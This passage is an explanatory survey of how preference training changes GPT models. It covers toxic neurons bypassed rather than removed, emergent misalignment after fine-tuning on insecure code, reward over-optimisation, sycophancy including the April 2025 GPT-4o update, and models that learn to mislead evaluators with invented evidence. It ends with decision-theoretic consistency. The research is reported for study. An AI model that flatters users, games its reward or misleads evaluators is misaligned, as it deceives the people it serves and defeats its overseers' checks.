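As a transformer processes text, each layer reads a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Many of the additions come from neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it responds, and a value vector v, which determines what it adds. If x is the residual stream and g is a fixed function that is close to zero when x and k do not match, a layer's neurons add

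$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(x\cdot k_i)$$

A neuron can therefore stop promoting insults in two ways: its value vector can change, or its response m can fall. Lee and colleagues worked out which had happened in five steps:

1. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's internal numbers. It was 94% accurate, and its weights gave them a direction that stands for toxicity.
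2. They found 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly in that direction. Those they examined most closely promoted swear words, insults and similar language.
3. They subtracted one of these vectors from the last layer while GPT-2 continued 1,199 openings chosen to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector's direction did affect the output.
4. They trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The score fell to 0.208.
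5. They compared the two models. The toxic value vectors had hardly changed, but their neurons responded less. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the keys that set those neurons off.

DPO trained GPT-2 to bypass its toxic neurons without removing them. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why DPO's changes to the model were so small and widely spread.

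*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, confirms that the weights barely change but finds a smaller role for the toxic neurons. The researchers studied GPT-2 medium and three newer open models. In each model before DPO, they reduced the toxic neurons' responses to their post-DPO levels and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in the other models. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, roughly half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it.

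Preference training can also raise a model's score by changing its style. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment on Gemma 2 2B in which the training could only strengthen or weaken features that researchers can interpret. The training improved the score mainly through features related to presentation and relied less on those related to concepts such as honesty.

These are small models, and the toxicity experiments trained them for a single narrow purpose. If the findings also hold for larger models, they would help explain why later training or unusual prompts can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

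### Emergent misalignment

One example of a surviving tendency comes from GPT-4o, which had already been through OpenAI's full post-training. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The harmful answers included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

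Betley and colleagues ran two controls, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The researchers concluded that the insecure code mattered less than the malicious intent it implied when nobody had asked for it. But after the second control's training, a later model, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions resembled the training data.

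The effect varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduces it in GPT-4o, where the largest rise was 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. It also cites a study that found no such effect in the open model Qwen3-32B. Among the open models the paper covers, those that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that code was not essential, since wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, while correct advice did not. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

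They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to look for features that became more active after the bad training. The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary web text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common.

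Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including malicious ones. Because a character who gives bad advice fits bad training examples, training on them strengthens that character and its other traits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment that identifies the relevant internal directions before any bad training. The account is still incomplete. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most features that changed had no clear connection with alignment, although those for sarcasm and manipulation grew stronger and those for refusal and empathy grew weaker.

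OpenAI's safety training did not consistently protect its models from becoming misaligned. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, the version with safety training became less misaligned than the one without.

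### Reversing the effect

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

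The model corrected with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original subject undoes more of the damage, while training in another subject mainly suppresses its spread.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features weakened by training on bad advice. One of them is normally most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, without further training. Evidently, the helpful assistant persona had remained in the models after that training, much as the toxic persona had remained after OpenAI's post-training.

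Some harmful tendencies can survive a much larger correction. Dubiński and colleagues further trained an already misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. In contexts that resembled the insecure code, however, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for a GPT-4o without the bad training. A test made up only of standard questions would have missed this small difference.

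### Is changed behaviour enough?

One view is that training should target behaviour, because a toxic feature that never affects an answer harms nobody. The GPT-2 experiment was a success by that standard. Lee and colleagues point out that its result matches DPO's objective, which is to make text less toxic while preserving as much of the original model as possible. A model also needs to represent insults to filter them from a forum or translate a novel that contains them. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making the model more aware of race, which also suggests that removing such knowledge should not be a general goal.

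This view is weak because it depends on the new behaviour holding in situations the training did not cover, and the dialect tests show that it may not. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls current methods "output suppressors" and proposes erasing the internal representations that produce toxic text. In GPT-2 small, this lowered the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.51 to 0.19, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The case for erasing toxicity is reasonable if the model does not also need to recognise toxic text. The case for erasing race is much weaker, because a model has to recognise race to treat people fairly.

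If strengthening an existing feature inside a model brings a harmful behaviour back, as it did with GPT-4o's toxic persona, training had not removed the behaviour. This is better evidence than a lower score on a safety test, which suppression and removal would both produce. It is also better evidence than finding the concept inside the model, since a model may use its representation of toxicity to avoid toxic text.

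Researchers could also test whether a tendency remains after post-training by counting how many examples the model needs to relearn it, and how many a similar model that never had the tendency needs to learn it. If the post-trained model needed 100 and the other needed 5,000, most of the tendency was probably still there. If both needed about 5,000, the training had probably removed it. Outside researchers can make this comparison with open models, but not with GPT-6, because OpenAI has not published its weights.

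## What new faults come from training on approval?

A GPT model learns hateful associations and malicious characters from its pre-training text. Reinforcement learning can add new faults, because a reward model predicts which answers people will approve of, and people sometimes approve of bad answers. A model trained on approval may flatter its users, argue persuasively for something false, or give nearly the same answer every time.

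### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

Suppose that a reward model's score S is an answer's true quality X plus a random error Z, and that both follow a bell curve centred on zero. Among the answers with score s, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, answers that score 4 have an average quality of only 2. Choosing the highest-scoring answers also favors those whose errors raised their scores. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

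With random error of this kind, high-scoring answers are worse than their scores suggest, but quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers in the comparison data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring length highly after the extra words have stopped helping. In other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, they had seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

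### Over-optimisation measured with a stand-in for people

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated this model as the "gold" standard of quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they used PPO to train a GPT-3 policy against each smaller reward model and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

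As training went on, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from, so it grows during training. α sets how fast true reward climbs, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) True reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

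With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve gives these results:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The starting model's average reward is 0, so the trained model is worse than the starting model when d is above 7.39.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise any sooner. The KL penalty protected no better than stopping early, since policies at the same KL distance had the same gold score with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

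Gao and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the value of fresh feedback. In the example above, a single run to d = 5 yields 0.98. If developers stopped at d = 2.5, collected new comparisons, trained a new reward model and went another 2.5, the two runs together would yield 2.71. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in each round, and they did not test it.

The gold standard in this experiment was itself a model of people's preferences. The curve therefore shows how a small reward model diverges from a large one, but it does not measure the human labellers' mistakes.

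Later work has extended the curve in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to the family of methods that includes DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. For M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

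$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K beyond the logarithm adds risk without adding any possible gain, so the safe distance grows only with the logarithm of the data. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, peak reward closely followed the square root of ln M. That quantity rises by just 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted ready-made answers instead of training a policy, and none of their labels came from people.

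### From raters' preferences to sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports it in all five assistants tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to India. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, though GPT-4 was the least affected.

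Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

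The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and used the model to score possible replies. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user outscored a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually outscored the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

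The reward model's effect on behaviour is less clear. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed. But some kinds of sycophancy decreased under best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

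### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the effect can go either way. They start from the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), with β now the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose that a user states a false belief and that the starting model agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ the average over correcting ones. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

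$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more likely if m₁ is larger than m₀, and less likely if it is smaller. Suppose that p is 30% and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Agreement then rises to 41% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 0.25. The change would be much smaller for a model that almost always gave the correcting answer before training. If p were 1%, agreement would rise only to 1.6% at β = 1.

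The reward gap depends on how strongly raters prefer agreeing or correcting answers, as well as how often, so a few blatant falsehoods that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the effect of weak optimisation depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine such pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction even though raters lean towards agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

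To see how often reward models favour agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts containing a false belief, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common as N grew, and on the rest it made it less common. Although the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it came from.

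### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

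The update passed OpenAI's checks before release. It generally did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process did not test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether users liked the answers.

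By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, according to VentureBeat (2025). The company said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It published the fuller account on May 2.

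OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when user trials went well.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some users could volunteer to try models early.
- Training and system prompts would steer models away from sycophancy, and feedback would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.
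- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, but the rule had little effect here because the reward favoured something else. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was worrying that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones OpenAI wanted.

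This is the best-documented case of approval training going wrong in a GPT model, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes a sycophancy score for either version or separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes.

### Evidence against a simple link

Agreeing with a user is often correct, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) points out, so the view that raters like flattery and models learn it from them is too simple. The study used a language model to grade three collections of human comparisons on how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points.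 The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The raters and their instructions therefore make a large difference, so the preference can't be blamed on human feedback in general.

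Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found causes of sycophancy other than human comparisons. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any further training. This supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. In another experiment, a model acted as the judge during training, with grading rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy in some runs and suppressed them in others. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points in a small Llama model. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. Even so, replacing human raters with written rules, as OpenAI has partly done, does not by itself remove the problem.

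Post-training may even protect a model from later becoming more sycophantic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself across repeated samples or differently worded prompts. (This is not consistency in the decision-theoretic sense.) They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base models but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned ones (−0.2 points).

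Africa and Mani credit RLHF with the protection, but the instruction-tuned models had received all of Meta's post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Before the consistency training, the researchers had also fine-tuned each model on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right, which taught it to confirm wrong answers too. The result therefore concerns how far later training amplifies an implanted fault, and it doesn't establish that instruction-tuned models flatter ordinary users less than base models do.

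### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Besides flattering users or their beliefs, a model could win approval by making its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two open models of 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

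After reinforcement learning, evaluators approved of the models' work more often, but the work was hardly more accurate. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
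| Reading | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried more tests of their own, so they had not become lazier. Wen and colleagues attribute the change to the answers. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

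These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. But the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is unknown, and the percentages in the table are not reliable estimates of it.

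### Loss of variety

Training on approval can also make a model's answers more alike. Suppose a model can begin a story in ten ways, each with a probability of 10%, and raters slightly favour one opening, so its reward is higher by 1. Raters comparing it directly with any one of the others would choose it 73% of the time. The ideal policy uses that opening 23% of the time at β = 1, but 86% of the time at β = 0.25, which is more consistently than the raters themselves would choose it.

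A rater who compares two answers cannot penalize a loss of variety, because each answer may be good on its own even if the whole set is repetitive. The reward model does not detect repetition either, since it scores one answer at a time. The KL penalty limits the loss, but it can preserve only the variety of the starting model. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) as evidence that the choice of training algorithm affects the diversity of a model's output, so the loss is probably greater with some methods than with others.

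### Remedies with measured results

Each of these faults arises because the reward leaves out something that users need. More comparisons will help if the reward model predicts raters' preferences poorly. But if the raters themselves prefer a persuasive falsehood, more comparisons of the same kind will only make the reward model reproduce that mistaken preference more accurately.

| Remedy | Measured result |
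|---|---|
| More comparisons or a larger reward model | True reward peaked higher in the experiments by Gao and colleagues |
| Correcting for length in methods such as DPO | Did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse |
| Adding a request for truthful answers to the text the reward model scores | Best-of-N sampling chose less sycophantic answers in the tests by Sharma and colleagues |
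| Subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward | Reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling in a 2024 study cited by Shapira and colleagues |
| Rewarding correct answers instead of approved ones | Raised accuracy and misled evaluators far less often, but in the disputed set-up of Wen and colleagues |

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, the penalty would also be 0.5. They have not tested it in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect when the model agrees with a user who is wrong. They warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors, just as it exploits those of a reward model.

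## What is decision-theoretic consistency, and does RLHF aim at it?

Decision theory, the study of rational belief and choice, sets standards for how probabilities and choices should fit together. A reader can often spot flattery or a false claim in a single answer, but has to compare several answers to find an inconsistency, since each may be reasonable on its own. RLHF doesn't train for consistency directly, though it may still move a model towards or away from it.

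### Probabilities and Dutch books

Suppose a user asks a model for the probability of rain tomorrow and, in another conversation, for the probability of no rain. The model answers 60% both times. If each answer is the price at which the model would buy or sell a bet that pays 1.00 if the event happens, someone could sell the model both bets for 1.20. Exactly one bet would pay out, so the model would lose 0.20 whether or not it rains. Decision theorists call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Answers of 40% and 40% would also guarantee a loss, because the other party could buy both bets for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

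The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities avoid every Dutch book exactly when they fit a single probability measure. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses this theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells the bet to the model. The measure is the largest profit per unit staked that the bettor can guarantee:

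$$L(p)=\max_{b}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega)-p_i\big),\qquad \sum_i|b_i|\le 1$$

Here ω is a possible outcome, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in ω and 0 otherwise. In the rain example, the bettor does best by splitting the stake equally between the two bets, and L is 0.10. If the answers were 60% and 40%, L would be zero.

### Money pumps and the four axioms

Some preferences can also lead to a guaranteed loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells a 1955 story about a candidate for a university post. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay. But the candidate prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the difference in pay is large. Starting with the full professorship,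 the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, then $20 for the associate post and $20 for the full professorship. The candidate now has the original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

Someone who knew the dean's whole plan could refuse the early trades. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the simple story, but describes other sequences of offers that exploit even someone who plans ahead.

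The candidate's preferences violate transitivity, one of the four axioms behind the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The axioms apply to lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome.

| Axiom | Requirement for any lotteries X, Y and Z |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z |
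| Independence | An agent that prefers X to Y still does so after mixing both with Z in the same proportion |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

An agent satisfies all four exactly when some function u gives each outcome o a utility such that the agent considers X at least as good as Y whenever

$$\sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o)\ \ge\ \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

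and only then. Choices between lotteries also reveal how far apart the utilities are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. If the traveller would just as soon go to Bangkok as take a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

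Independence is easy to break without noticing. Suppose that a model makes these two recommendations:

- take $3,000 for certain instead of an 80% chance of $4,000
- take a 20% chance of $4,000 instead of a 25% chance of $3,000

Set the utility of winning nothing at 0. The recommendation to take the certain money requires

$$u(3000)>0.80\,u(4000)$$

The recommendation to take the 20% chance requires

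$$0.20\,u(4000)>0.25\,u(3000),\quad\text{or}\quad 0.80\,u(4000)>u(3000)$$

No utility function can meet both conditions. The second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, which cuts the 80% chance to 20% and the 100% chance to 25%. Under the independence axiom, that mixing should not reverse the preference. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that many people make both choices.

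### Testing choices from a budget

No experiment can ask a model about every possible lottery, but economists can test whether a limited number of purchases are consistent by using the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A buyer who chooses one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals that they like the chosen bundle at least as much. Chains of such choices reveal further preferences. The buyer violates GARP if a chain shows that they like bundle A at least as much as bundle B, but they chose B when A would have cost less.

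Suppose that a model has £10 to spend on apples and loaves:

| | Apple price | Loaf price | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | £8 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | £8 |

On each day the model could have bought the other day's bundle and kept £2. If it prefers having more, no utility function explains both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function with diminishing returns explains all of them.

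The usual measure of how badly choices violate GARP is the critical cost efficiency index. Under this measure, a bundle counts as affordable only if it costs less than a fraction e of the budget, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the index is 0.8, because at that level the rejected bundles no longer cost less than the reduced budget. Choices that satisfy GARP have an index of 1.

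Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget. Drawing prices at random makes such ties practically impossible. Economists have also developed indices of how much money a trader could extract from the buyer. These are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in a purchase, which makes them awkward to use in training.

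GARP doesn't test whether a model's choices under uncertainty reflect stable beliefs. Suppose a model can buy two payouts, one for rain tomorrow and one for dry weather. When they cost the same, it buys more of the rain payout. When the dry-weather payout costs twice as much, it buys more of the dry-weather payout. If extra money is worth less the more one has, the first choice implies that rain is at least as likely as dry weather, and the second implies that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. Andrews proposes to detect such conflicts with a condition that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. It holds exactly when one set of probabilities and one utility function with this diminishing value of money explain all the choices.

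### Values, accuracy and fluent prose

A model can pass all these tests and still be dangerous. If it always preferred the outcome in which more people died, its choices would fit a utility function perfectly.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. If it gives rain in the Sahara a 90% chance every day, and no rain 10%, its probabilities are consistent but badly wrong. A model's probabilities can also match the frequencies of many events while contradicting one another elsewhere. Polished writing is no sign of consistency, because a model can produce well-written arguments for each of two incompatible recommendations.

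### Is expected utility the right standard?

Completeness is probably the most doubtful of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of 60. A model that declined to rank these would violate the axiom, but many philosophers would not call that irrational. Gustafsson disagrees and offers a money-pump argument for completeness too.

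Another disputed case is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A cautious agent may prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black would each need a chance below 50% in the unknown urn. Andrews notes that some people might want this caution in a system that faces real uncertainty. Weaker axioms allow it, for instance by letting an agent use a range of probabilities and choose the option with the best worst case.

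The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among the main challenges to expected utility theory, and some rival theories would allow both choices in the $4,000 example. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that expected utility theory is incomplete as a theory of rationality because it doesn't explain how an agent should reason about its preferences.

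Failing some consistency tests is more serious than failing others. Assigning a 60% probability each to rain and no rain is very hard to defend, but paying extra for certainty or refusing to rank two goods may be reasonable.

### Single answers and related prompts

The RLHF objective adds up the rewards of single answers, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, and each reward depends on only one prompt. If a model answers 60% to both questions about rain, a reward model that scores one conversation at a time can't penalise the inconsistency. Supervised fine-tuning has the same limitation. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several answers together, but these all responded to the same prompt, so the rankings didn't test consistency across prompts either.

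Consistency can still emerge as a side effect of training for accuracy. Accurate answers don't contradict one another, so training on enough related questions should remove contradictions among the answers. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for correct forecasts and found fewer exploitable contradictions among them, though the reward did not target contradictions. Pres and colleagues accept that training on single answers can produce consistency when the data cover enough cases, but they doubt that more data will be enough, since sycophancy and factual contradictions persist in models that have already learned from most available text.

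Reward models can also have trouble matching an answer to the right prompt. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) paired similar questions, such as one about the primary colours of light and one about those of pigments, and tested whether a reward model scored the right answer above the answer to the other question. Reward models with 7 billion parameters did so 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people and 50% for guessing. Those models are small and old, so their results are a poor guide to OpenAI's current reward models.

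The reward only resembles a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure strength of preference by the risks an agent would accept, as in the traveller's lottery, while the Bradley–Terry formula estimates it from how often people choose one answer over another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two corrections that nearly everyone would prefer, one to a spelling mistake and one to dangerous medical advice. The formula assigns both the same value. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best model from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show whether an improvement on one prompt outweighs a loss on another.

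They also tested a remedy, asking labellers how much they would pay for the better answer, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on simple choices.

### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula gives every answer to a prompt one score, so its ranking is always transitive. A group's preferences may not be. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use an example with three raters:

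| Preference | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Red | Green | Blue |
| Middle | Blue | Red | Green |
| Lowest | Green | Blue | Red |

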